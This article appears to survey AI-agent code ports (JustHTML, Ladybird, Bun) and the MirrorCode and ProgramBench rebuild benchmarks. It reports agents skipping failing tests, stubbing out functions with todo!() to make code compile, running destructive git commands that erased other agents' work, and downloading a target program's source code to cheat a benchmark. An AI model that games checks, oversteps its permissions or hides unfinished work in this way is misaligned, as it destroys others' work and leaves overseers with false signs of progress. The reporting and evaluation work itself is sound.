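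Having a finished parser to copy from may not be the only reason the port took an afternoon when the original took two months. Stenström worked in his spare time, wrote the parser twice and spent a lot of effort on speed. The models had also improved, and he says he made little progress before Claude Sonnet 3.7. A fair test would give the same model the same suite with and without JustHTML's code, but nobody seems to have tried this.

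Kyle Howells's Swift port, described in *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*, suggests that having a reference implementation doesn't guarantee a quick port. His agent, Claude Opus 4.5, had the tests and both the Python and JavaScript parsers, and still took two days. The first real version passed 53% of the tests, and a few hours later the parser passed 97.3%. When it passed 1,763 of the 1,770 tree tests, the agent labelled the last seven "remaining edge cases" and moved on to new features. Howells had trouble getting the agent to return to them, so he had a fresh agent delete the code that skipped the tests, then told the first one to continue. The commit that fixed the last failures added only 34 lines to the code that builds the tree.

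Anil Madhavapeddy also ported JustHTML to OCaml, as html5rw, which passes all 8,888 tests in its own report.

Each parser made the next one easier to specify. JustHTML took its initial structure from html5ever, the JavaScript and OCaml versions were modeled on JustHTML, and Howells's agent could consult two earlier parsers. The later versions also drew on JustHTML for things that html5lib-tests does not cover. Willison and Howells copied the design of its API, the set of functions that other programs call. Howells also tried his parser on the pages that had crashed JustHTML, and it did not crash on any of them.

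Howells's own fuzzer then found a new crash. The parser had passed every test, but this text sent it into endless recursion when it treated the text as the contents of a drop-down list:

```html
<table></table><li><table></table>
```

Shorter versions of the text caused no trouble. Neither the suite nor the earlier parsers' crashes had included this exact combination.

The ports were slower than html5ever. In Howells's benchmarks, quoted by Willison (2025) in *swift-justhtml*, html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript version 1,035, the Swift version 1,313 and JustHTML 4,189.

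### The same bytecode, byte for byte

Ladybird's developers wanted to replace C++ with a language that prevents most memory errors. They tried Swift and then chose Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes the first port, which covered the front end of the JavaScript engine LibJS. The front end consists of a lexer, which splits the program's text into words and symbols, a parser and a bytecode generator. Kling used Claude Code and Codex to port it in about two weeks, producing about 25,000 lines of Rust. He estimates that the port would have taken him multiple months by hand.

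A small function shows what the front end does:

```js
function f(a, b) { return a + b * 2; }
```

JavaScript multiplies before it adds, so the parser puts the multiplication lower in the tree. LibJS prints the tree for `a + b * 2` roughly like this:

```
BinaryExpression (+)
├─ Identifier "a"
└─ BinaryExpression (*)
   ├─ Identifier "b"
   └─ NumericLiteral 2
```

The generator works through the tree and emits instructions that store intermediate results in numbered registers. In simplified notation, the bytecode could be:

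```
Mul     r1, b, 2
Add     r1, a, r1
Return  r1
```

The first instruction multiplies `b` by 2 and puts the result in register 1. The second adds `a` and puts the sum in the same register. Another correct compiler might put the sum in a new register instead:

```
Mul     r1, b, 2
Add     r2, a, r1
Return  r2
```

The function returns the same value either way, so test262 can't detect the difference between the two versions. Kling's acceptance rule could, because it required the Rust front end to produce exactly the same syntax tree and bytecode as the C++ one.

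### What the comparison adds to test262

Kling checked the rule on 52,898 test262 tests and 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests and found no regressions. Ladybird (2026) also has a mode that runs both front ends on every script and stops the program as soon as their trees or bytecode differ. Kling browsed the web in this mode, so every script on the pages he visited became a test, without anyone having to write down the expected result.

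The comparison catches mistakes that test262 misses. If the port used an unnecessary register or instruction, programs would run a little slower but every test would still pass. The printed syntax trees also include the line and column of each element (Kling, Groh and Tuin, 2026, *LibJS*). If the port recorded a wrong column, programs would run normally, but an error message might point to the wrong place, and test262 would miss this because it checks an error's type, not its position. The comparison is useful even for tests that the old engine fails, because a pass count can't show whether the new engine fails them in the same way.

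The old front end needed preparation first. Ladybird's list of changes includes one that makes the C++ code process variables and instructions in a fixed order, and another that lets it output trees and bytecode as text. Without a fixed order, two correct front ends could number the same variables differently, and the agents would have wasted time on differences that didn't matter.

A port can produce identical output and still be unsafe. About 14 hours after the Rust code entered the project, Kling fixed a crash that involved the garbage collector. The Rust code kept pointers that the collector couldn't find. If the collector ran during a compilation, it could free objects still in use, and the engine would crash later. Five of the functions that start a compilation already prevented this, but two did not. The comparison could easily miss the fault because the bytecode was the same whenever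 the collector didn't run during compilation.

### Why improvements had to wait

Under this rule, improvements fail along with mistakes. If the C++ front end had used the extra register in the example and the agents had found a way to do without it, the Rust version would have been slightly better but would have failed the comparison. Kling therefore had the agents copy how the C++ code assigns registers, and he admits that the result reads like translated C++ instead of normal Rust. Anyone who fixes a bug in the Rust version also has to fix it in the C++ version.

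While both front ends were in use, developers also had to do new work twice. On 11 March, Kling changed both the C++ and the Rust code to use new instructions that move two or three values at once, which made one benchmark about 7% faster. Later that month, Ladybird deleted the old front end, about 20,000 lines of C++. In April, Kling removed an unnecessary instruction from the start of simple functions, a change that would have failed the comparison a few weeks earlier.

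Some improvements didn't conflict with the rule because they didn't need to affect the bytecode. In March, Ladybird moved parsing to background threads, which was straightforward in safe Rust, and made the syntax tree nodes smaller, which saved 15% of memory when parsing large scripts.

In March, Ladybird also replaced its regular-expression engine with a newly designed one. The old engine went straight from parsing to bytecode, while the new one builds a tree first so that it can optimise the pattern. The new engine's bytecode could hardly match the old engine's, so the developers imported the regular-expression tests of V8 and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. One benchmark became about six times faster. It isn't clear how much agents contributed, but the case shows that a team relying on tests can change a design to make it faster.

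Two months later, Ladybird moved its own HTML parser to Rust. Ladybird checked that the old and new parsers built the same trees for around 7,000 websites, and the new one was about 10% faster. This check left more room to improve the code than the LibJS one because it compared only the finished trees, which the HTML standard already specifies. The LibJS check compared bytecode, an internal detail that a JavaScript engine's developers can normally change as they like. Requiring bytecode to match makes the check stricter but rules out more design changes.

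### How closely to direct the agents

Willison's agent wrote over 1,100 lines per prompt, while Kling used hundreds of small prompts that produced roughly 30 to 125 lines each. Kling decided what to port, in what order, and what the Rust code should look like. Afterwards he asked several models to check the code for mistakes and bad patterns.

Kling supervised far more closely than Willison, even though his automatic check was stricter. This makes sense given what each program was for. Willison was experimenting, while Kling's front end was for a browser, which runs code from strangers. It also had to work with a garbage collector written in C++, and other people would have to maintain it. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code* (2026), Willison says he now labels libraries he hasn't fully reviewed as alpha versions until he has used them enough in production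 to stake his reputation on them. In June, in a passage Willison quoted, Kling wrote that the people who introduce changes to Ladybird must also answer for the consequences.

Stenström was somewhere in between. He reviewed the code and made every commit himself, but he doesn't understand all of the algorithms. He argues that nobody needs to understand code if there is a way to prove that it works, just as most programmers don't know how their instructions operate the transistors in a processor. His argument is more convincing for HTML parsing than for most software because html5lib-tests covers the standard thoroughly. Even so, he discovered the code that mirrored the tests only because he looked at the code, and Howells had to notice that his own agent was skipping seven tests.

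### Copyright in a port

The HTML parsers drew on other people's code, whereas Ladybird ported its own. Willison asked whether his version infringed the copyright of JustHTML or html5ever. He decided to treat it as a derivative work, which open-source licences allow, and kept Stenström's licence and copyright notice.

Madhavapeddy did much the same. In *AoAH Day 15*, quoted by Willison (2025), he says that most of the architecture of his OCaml version came from JustHTML, so he made the licence joint with Stenström. He did not trace the code back to html5ever, though he thinks he probably should have. Stenström considers it unclear whether JustHTML is derived from html5ever. He asked an agent to look for remaining similarities, and it found only things that are also in the HTML standard. He added the html5ever developers to his licence anyway.

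Willison is also unsure whether he can claim copyright in code that a model wrote. He suspects that directing the model is enough under US law, but stresses that he is not a lawyer. Madhavapeddy hesitates to add his parser to OCaml's central package collection because the language already has excellent HTML parsers, and adding his might drive away the people who maintain them.

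## Bun's port from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. People download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had agents port all of its Zig code to Rust. The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, not counting comments. By comparison, Kling's agents produced about 25,000 lines of Rust for one part of one JavaScript engine. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the Bun port took 11 days.

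Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the port, so he had an interest in showing that the port went well. Most of the details come from him, but Bun's code and history are public, and outsiders have checked parts of his account.

### Why Sumner gave up Zig

In Zig, as in C, the programmer must free memory that the program no longer needs. A program that fails to free memory leaks it, and one that uses memory after freeing it may crash or corrupt its data. Managing memory is especially hard in Bun because it is built around JavaScriptCore, Safari's engine, whose garbage collector manages some of the memory while Bun's own code manages the rest. In one bug fixed in the last Zig version of Bun, a program could crash if it reset a compression stream while a write was still running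 in the background.

Zig programmers have to write clean-up code wherever it is needed, while a Rust type can define its clean-up once and the compiler inserts it wherever a value of that type goes out of scope. The Rust compiler also rejects most code that would use freed memory. Programmers can get around these checks by marking code as `unsafe`, which they have to do when calling a library written in C.

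Sumner had long ruled out a rewrite because he thought it would take a small team a year, during which Bun would get no fixes or new features. At first he only wanted to spend a week finding out whether the new model could do it. On 5 May, two days after the start, he said on Hacker News that the code might never become part of Bun (Techzine, *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*), but he merged it nine days later.

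### Tests that don't depend on Zig

Bun itself runs its TypeScript tests. This is one of them, slightly shortened:

```ts
const text = "a = " + "{ b = ".repeat(25_000) + "1" + " }".repeat(25_000);
expect(() => Bun.TOML.parse(text)).toThrow(RangeError);
```

The first line builds a text in TOML, a format for configuration files, with 25,000 nested tables. The second checks that Bun reports a RangeError instead of crashing. The test doesn't refer to Zig or to any function inside Bun, so it also works on a version of Bun written in any other language. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions.

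This test also shows how a regression suite differs from a conformance suite. It required an error because of a limit in the Zig parser, although the TOML format doesn't require one. The Rust parser used less stack memory and read all 25,000 tables, so it failed the test.

The agents could also read the Zig code, and the reviewing agents compared each new file with the original. Sumner doesn't describe a rule like Ladybird's, which required both versions to produce identical output, so the tests had to catch any errors the reviewers missed.

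### A guide and a table

Sumner could port Bun piece by piece or all at once. He preferred all at once because of his experience with a similar choice in 2021, when he began Bun by porting another program's code from Go to Zig by hand. A gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the result to look like translated Zig, with the same structure as before, so that his team could still navigate the code. He was willing to leave improvements until after the release.

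Before the agents wrote any Rust, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says the guide is about 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules. One bans Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun has its own. Another lets an agent rearrange code to satisfy Rust's memory checks if it leaves a note for later readers.

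The second document was a table of lifetimes, the periods during which pieces of memory stay valid. Rust code often has to specify these where Zig code doesn't. For example, a record of a web request may own the text of the address and have to free it, or it may only point to text that another part of the program will free. The address field can have the type `[]const u8` in Zig in both cases, but in Rust it might be `Box<[u8]>` in the first and `&'a [u8]` in the second. An agent that sees only one file may not be able to tell which is right, so Sumner had agents trace how the program used every field of every data structure and write down the answer for the other agents. Two reviewing agents checked each complicated case, and Sumner read both documents himself.

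He then tried the whole procedure on three of the 1,448 Zig files.

### One writer, two critics

Sumner ran the port as about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out tasks to many copies of Claude. In most of them, one agent did the work, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows, saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner's reason is that an agent, like a human programmer, is biased toward getting its own code accepted.

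The reviewers caught some subtle mistakes. In one, code for starting other programs passed a pipe, a channel for data, to a C library to be closed. The library keeps the pipe's address and frees its memory a moment later. But Rust's automatic clean-up, one of Sumner's main reasons for the port, would have freed that memory at the end of the block of code. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe and freed it a second time. The code still compiled, because the compiler can't check what a C library does with an address.

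The translation itself went wrong within two minutes. Carlini had given every agent its own copy of the repository, but Bun's was too large for that, so agents shared folders. One agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside all uncommitted changes in a folder, including other agents' work. Another ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which deletes those changes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid slow commands and every git command except committing a specific file. He then split the work among four folders with 16 agents each.

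At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. When they had finished, none of it worked.

| Stage | Rough duration | What checked the work |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the files | 2 days | reviewing agents |
| Fixing compiler errors | 12 hours | Rust compiler, reviewing agents |
| Running tests on one machine | 2 days | test suite, reviewing agents |
| Running tests on all platforms | 3 days | test suite |

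The durations are Gergely's. Preparation, false starts and cleaning up took most of the remaining time.

### 16,000 errors and a shortcut

The Rust compiler was the agents' first automatic check on the new code. It can check a program that doesn't run yet, and it reports the file and line of each error, but it can't check whether the program does what Bun should do.

The agents first had to deal with circular dependencies. Sumner wanted to divide the code into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately, but two crates can't depend on each other. The Zig code had been a single unit, so it had many circular dependencies. One workflow worked out where to put the code that caused them, and another moved it.

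The compiler could then report about 16,000 errors. For each crate, the workflow ran the compiler once, saved the errors to a file and grouped them by source file, so that many agents could work at once without interfering with one another. The agents did most of this work overnight on 6 May.

Sumner had asked for all the crates to compile, and some agents found an easy way to do that. They replaced functions that had errors with stubs, which are functions with nothing useful inside. A made-up example:

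```rust
fn file_size(path: &Path) -> u64 {
    todo!()
}
```

This compiles, and the program stops with an error only if something calls the function. Agents also began to write suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and he reports that both habits had stopped a few hours later. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand, because the same mistake might turn up in hundreds of other files.

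### From 972 failing files to none

The first goal for the compiled program was to print its version number. It crashed as soon as it started. After fixing the crash, the agents got Bun's commands working one by one, starting with the test command because they needed it for everything that followed.

They then worked through the test files in random batches of about 100. Some of the tests open as many network connections as the system allows, write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes. Asking the agents to be careful wasn't enough, so Sumner put hard limits on the memory and processor time each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

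When the suite first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, nearly a quarter of the total. Two days later, 23 failed. Linux passed the whole suite almost a day before Windows, the last of the six platforms to pass. For about three more days, later changes and perhaps unreliable tests caused new failures. All six platforms passed together on 14 May. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

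### What 11 days cost

The port added 1,009,272 lines in 6,778 commits. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public API prices, or roughly 16 cents a line, compared with 20 cents for Carlini's compiler. Even with all the reviews included, the agents produced 690 million output tokens, about 680 per line. That is half of Carlini's figure, presumably because translating an existing program takes less trial and error than designing a new one.

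Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. He admits that Bun would never have spent that year and would realistically have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. Gergely compares the port's $165,000 cost to the annual base salary of one engineer at a mid-tier US company. Sumner's estimate is a guess, and if it is three times too high, the same work by hand would have cost about as much as the port but taken far longer.

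The $165,000 does not include Sumner's time. He spent most of the 11 days reading what the agents produced and adjusting the workflows. Gergely thinks anyone who wants to repeat the port needs an extremely good test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code thoroughly. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, so few projects could find a better-qualified supervisor.

### Nineteen regressions

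By 8 July, Bun's team had fixed all 19 known regressions. The whole test suite had passed before the merge, so it had caught none of them, and the two reviewers assigned to each piece of code had missed them too.

Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Bun's development server can update a web page while the programmer is still editing it. For this it keeps a graph of the page's files. With simplified names, the Zig code had this line:

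```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

An agent translated it like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to the graph and check that it ends up in the expected position. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument before calling it, and this adds the file. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro that expands into the check in debug builds, which programmers use to find bugs. Release builds, the faster versions that users get, omit both the check and the call to `insert_stale` inside it. The file never enters the graph, and some pages built with the React library fail to update.

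The usual way to avoid this is to separate the two steps:

```rust
let position = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(position == expected);
```

The bug doesn't appear in debug builds, which the agents seem to have used for at least some of their local testing. A reviewer comparing the Zig and Rust files could also miss it, because the two lines look alike. The mistake is well known among Rust programmers, but to catch it an agent has to re-examine a line that looks finished.

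Another regression came from a placeholder that was never replaced. Bun stores long file names in a list that grows in blocks. The Zig code used blocks of 2,048, while the port used 64, with a comment marking 64 as a placeholder until a later phase. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it. The lower limit also exposed an old bug in the Zig code, which could write just past the end of a table that few projects could have filled before. The port had copied the bug, but Rust checks such accesses, so Bun stopped with an error instead of corrupting its memory.

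Other bugs were smaller. The Rust version of a text conversion function crashed on a stray byte at the end, which the Zig version had ignored. A mistake in handling colour codes made Bun print the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had been on bad terms with Sumner for some time. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks how the test suite could be good enough to rely on for a million lines of unreviewed code if it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. He also disagrees with Sumner that the choice was between a stricter style guide and a language that prevents mistakes. In his view, projects get rid of bugs mainly by spending time on them, which Bun had not done.

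The 19 regressions show that Kelley is right that passing the tests did not rule out new bugs. But the bugs in the Zig version are weak evidence of how many mistakes the suite misses, because users saw only the mistakes that the tests had missed. The 972 files that failed at first suggest that the suite caught many others. The suite was also better suited to checking the port than to finding the old memory bugs, which often depended on two things happening in an unlucky order that ordinary tests rarely trigger. A port mostly risks breaking everyday behaviour, which the tests check well.

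Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the Zig code and checked whether the reviewing agents were finding real differences, so "unreviewed" is also too strong. But he can't have read a million lines carefully in 11 days, and the agents that did were copies of the model that wrote the code.

Sumner's best evidence comes from Claude Code, which switched to the Rust version of Bun on 17 June. He says that hardly anyone noticed, apart from a 10% faster start on Linux. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. With millions of machines running the program for weeks, a serious fault in the parts of Bun that it uses would soon show up, but this is a much weaker test of the rest. For example, a coding agent in a terminal has little reason to update React pages in a browser, so it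 would probably never trigger the `debug_assert!` bug.

Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, ran a memory-leak test repeatedly on both versions. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing, while the Rust version's never exceeded about 118 megabytes in 4,096 rounds. With the Rust version, a database connection pool that used to get stuck after a pause also recovered. Sumner had hoped to remove these kinds of faults.

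Since the merge, Bun has also run a fuzzer on its parsers continuously. After 100 billion runs, it had led to only about 15 fixes. That is reassuring about the parsers, but the fuzzer doesn't test the networking or file code. Sumner writes that Bun was already fuzzing other parts of the Zig version, whereas Kelley says Bun's team told him they weren't fuzzing anything. They may be describing different periods.

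Sumner's last argument is that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the port pass. Tests could still have been changed, and Techzine reports that critics accused Bun of altering some so that the Rust version would pass. An alteration can be legitimate, as with the TOML test, which the new parser failed because it did better than the old one. But the absence of skipped or deleted tests doesn't show whether all the alterations were legitimate.

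### How safe is the Rust code?

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), written by an AI a week after the merge, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and concluded that most could be removed. In July, Sumner reported about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, covering roughly 4% of the code, so little had changed. Most of the blocks are a single line, often a call to a C library that Bun will keep using.

A mistake involving `unsafe` code can also cause problems in the other 96%. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a bug report from May, describes a function for storing file paths that discarded the information about how long a path would remain valid. Ordinary code could then use the path after the program had freed it, without a compiler error. The proposed fix was to mark the function as `unsafe`, which warns programmers but doesn't remove the danger.

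The port therefore gave Bun only some of Rust's benefits. Bun immediately gained automatic clean-up and a list of places to inspect, which Zig had not provided. Making those places safe requires design changes, which a faithful translation postpones.

### Fourteen weeks to a release

In May, Sumner was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release the port. Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. That interval was nearly nine times as long as the port itself had taken.

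The port was also late. In June Sumner promised it for 7 July, and by 17 August he was promising it for "tomorrow", according to the announcements collected in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* by Piirainen, a long-time user. Piirainen also counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting to be accepted. Agents were writing fixes and features faster than the project could accept them.

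Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, argues that $165,000 is a misleading price because it leaves out the test servers, the staff and all the AI use after the merge. He calculates that if the work still cost $10,000 a day, the total was approaching $800,000 by late July. The daily figure is an assumption, and some of the money would have paid for new features unrelated to the port. But he is right that the 11 days produced a version that passed the tests, and that releasing it took many more weeks of work. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, regards those months of refinement as part of the achievement, since agents did much of that work too.

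*Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) lists over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3. It also reports large savings in memory and processor time, many of which come from changes to memory management that Bun could have made in Zig. Kelley had similarly argued in July that Bun could have achieved in Zig the smaller program file and higher speed that Sumner credited to Rust.

The release also passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older runtime that Bun is designed to imitate. Node's developers wrote these tests for their own program, so the tests are less likely than Bun's own to miss problems that Bun's developers overlooked. The Bun project now runs them on every change.

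Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for another 202 issues, and version 1.4.3 fixed 166 in October. These totals don't show how many bugs the port caused, because they also include older bugs and missing features, and Bun now has many more agents looking for things to fix. The last published count of bugs caused by the port seems to be the 19 regressions from July, before most users had tried the new version.

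Bun 1.4.3 also includes a Rust port of TypeScript's type checker, which passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests. Sumner (2026) writes in *Bun v1.4.3* that such tests aren't enough for something this complex. Bun's team therefore took 72 popular open-source projects, deliberately broke their configuration, and ran both the original checker and the port on them. Every error had to match in file, line, column and error code.

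## Programs rebuilt from their observed behaviour: MirrorCode and ProgramBench

The agents that ported Bun could read the Zig code as well as run it. An agent without the source code can still run the old program to see what any input should produce, but it has to work out the rules by experiment and design the new program itself.

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI agents can rebuild programs from their observed behaviour. In MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%. In ProgramBench, which comes mainly from researchers at Meta and Stanford, the same model rebuilt none of the 200 programs. The tasks are almost the same, so the difference in results must come from the details of the benchmarks.

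### A program to run but not read

As an invented example, suppose the original program picks columns from a table. Its manual explains that `1-3` selects the first three columns but doesn't mention `3-1`, which could cause an error, select nothing or reverse the order. The agent can find out by trying it:

```
$ ./original 3-1 people.csv
city,age,name
Oslo,41,Ada
```

The original program outputs its columns in reverse, so the copy must too. A written standard may leave such a case open, but a working program always has some behaviour to copy. However, the agent learns only how the program handles the inputs it tries.

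This method needs no standard or existing tests, but it needs a program that behaves the same way every time and works offline. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) left out a chess client that finds opponents on lichess.org and a reader for Wikipedia articles, because both need the internet. It also discarded tests that the original program didn't pass every time.

### How MirrorCode works

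MirrorCode's 25 target programs include interpreters, Unix utilities, compression and cryptography tools, and software for biologists. The agent gets the program, its documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access and can't use third-party libraries.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original programs' test suites and from real-world data, and wrote others with help from language models. Each test runs a command, and the copy passes only if everything it prints, including error messages, matches the original's output exactly. On average, 34% of the tests are held out, and the agent can run the rest any number of times. A program counts as solved only if the copy passes every test, including the held-out ones.

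An agent could also cheat by writing a few lines that pass each command to the original program. Epoch prevents this by scoring the copy on a separate system that doesn't have the original. In a trial, Epoch told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

The task sets the programming language. On Epoch's public leaderboard, models must rebuild each program in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Models have been trained on far less Ada than Go, and few of the target programs are likely to have an Ada version that a model could have memorized.

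Rein and co-authors criticise other benchmarks for spending only about $1 to $10 on tasks that would take a person weeks. Most attempts in their own paper could use up to a billion tokens, with no time limit. The leaderboard allows ten billion tokens and seven days.

### Rebuilding gotree

In the best-known result, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for the tree diagrams that show how species are related, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Rein and co-authors believe an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would make the agent 6 to 49 times as fast.

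The range is wide because the time a human would need is estimated by judgement. METR instead bases its time horizons on timing people, at least for the shorter tasks. The comparison also depends on what the engineer has to deliver. Few customers would pay for a toolkit to match every error message of an older one, and an engineer who only had to write an equally useful toolkit might finish much sooner.

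Nobody has solved gotree under MirrorCode's own rule. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch still describes the program as solved, which seems fair for most purposes. "Solved" therefore has two meanings in discussions of this benchmark.

Another widely reported run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The agent was attempting one of the largest programs, not gotree, and must have been working without the leaderboard's seven-day limit. Epoch's summary doesn't identify the model or the program, or include whether the copy worked. The run is therefore evidence that an agent can keep working for 19 days, but not that it can finish a job of that length. It also cost less than $6 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree, so duration is a poor measure of how much work an agent did.

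### Scores at release

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports scores at release of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, mostly on simple programs such as a calendar. Costs followed no clear trend. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

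These scores appear to include the small programs, which every model tested could rebuild reliably. The leaderboard uses only the 15 medium and large programs, with three attempts in each language. Leaderboard scores can't be compared with the 56%, because the programs are harder on average and the budget is usually ten times larger. Rein and co-authors describe the benchmark as not fully solved.

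Clark, in *Import AI 466*, quotes a higher figure from the MirrorCode paper: 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect copy, counting every model and language. That figure reflects what is possible with many attempts, while the 56% is closer to what a user could expect from one attempt with the best model.

### An interpreter for Pkl

The largest success that Clark mentions is pkl, which has 61,000 lines of code. Pkl is Apple's language for configuration files, and its files can contain calculations, as in this small example:

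```
price = 40
total = price * 3
```

The pkl program reads this and prints the same two lines with 120 as the total. To do that, it needs a parser and an interpreter, much like the JavaScript engines. Pkl also has functions, types and classes, and Opus 4.7 wrote a copy that gets all of them right, without seeing how the original works.

This seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that no model solved any of the large programs. Epoch may count pkl as medium-sized, or the copy may have been nearly perfect, like the copies of gotree. The number of lines is only a rough guide to difficulty. Another target, qsv_select, only selects and reorders the columns of a table, but it is listed at 87,000 lines, probably because the count covers the whole toolkit it belongs to.

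### Nearly right, but not exactly

The Decoder reports that when an agent fails at a MirrorCode program, its copy usually still passes at least 90% of the tests. Of the eight programs that no model copied perfectly, four had a copy that passed more than 99%. The best copies of gotree missed one test, so gotree must be one of those four.

The agents had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also did badly on part of the mathematics program Giac and on mailauth, which checks whether an email comes from its apparent sender.

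Clark doesn't explain these failures, but they may come from features of the programs. Ruff has hundreds of rules, many with their own exceptions, and an agent has to discover all of them. A mathematics program can often write the same answer in several ways. If Giac prints `x*(x+1)` and the copy prints `(x+1)*x`, the copy is right but fails the test. To match Giac's order, the agent would have to work out how Giac arranges terms internally, which its manual is unlikely to explain. Mailauth relies on cryptographic signatures, and an agent working in a language without built-in cryptography has to write the cryptography too.

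All the targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI tested the models for signs that they had memorised each program. The models rebuilt several programs without showing such signs, and failed to rebuild some that they seemed to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

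### Two hundred programs, none rebuilt

ProgramBench has eight times as many programs as MirrorCode, which is possible because agents did most of the preparation. For each program, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 built it from source, then wrote tests by reading the code and trying out commands. The agent tracked which lines of the original code the tests ran and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. About four-fifths of the tests are new, and the rest come from the projects' existing suites. The median program has 770 tests.

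Yang, Lieret and colleagues discarded any test that a dummy program could pass. On test262, tests of this kind let a program that did nothing score 79%. They also had the agent rewrite weak tests, such as those that checked only the exit code, which reduced the share of tests that a dummy could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%.

One of the remaining tests, for the compression program zstd, compresses some random data and verifies the file with zstd. It then sets one byte in the middle to 255 and requires a second verification to fail. About once in 256 runs, that byte should already be 255, so the file doesn't change and even the real zstd fails the test. An occasional fault like this hardly affects an average, but it matters when a single failure decides the result.

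The agents had six hours and up to 1,000 steps per program, could use any language, and never saw the tests. They worked in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). The models did best on small tools such as fzf, which searches lists, and worst on programs such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

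Even the copies that passed at least 75% of the tests were much smaller than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files. GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in about 40% of its runs it never changed a file it had written. Like test262, the tests don't measure speed.

The agents had no internet access because, in early trials, Opus 4.5 recognised one of the programs from its help text and downloaded the source code. In a later experiment, the researchers allowed internet access but told the models not to look up the code. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs as cheating and about 20% of the runs by Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The judges often disagreed, for example about whether an agent may read the code of a library that the original program uses.

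### Why the scores differ so much

| | MirrorCode at release | ProgramBench at release |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | about two-thirds on average | none |
| What a test compares | all printed output, exactly | selected parts of the behaviour |
| Limits per run | usually 1 billion tokens | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Programming language | set by the task | the agent's choice |
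| Fully rebuilt by Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

The size of ProgramBench's largest programs can't explain a score of zero, because the median program has only 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree. The largest programs are the best known. SQLite has about 75,000 lines, PHP 278,000 and FFmpeg 486,000, not counting the libraries they use.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the gap either, because both benchmarks use it. MirrorCode's individual tests are also stricter. A ProgramBench test for the DuckDB database loads a table of two people and selects those with a value above 150. It passes as long as "Bob" appears in the output and "Alice" doesn't, while a MirrorCode test would compare every character. Most ProgramBench runs also fell well short of passing every test. Only 207 of the 1,800 runs passed at least 75% of the tests, whereas failed MirrorCode runs usually pass 90%.

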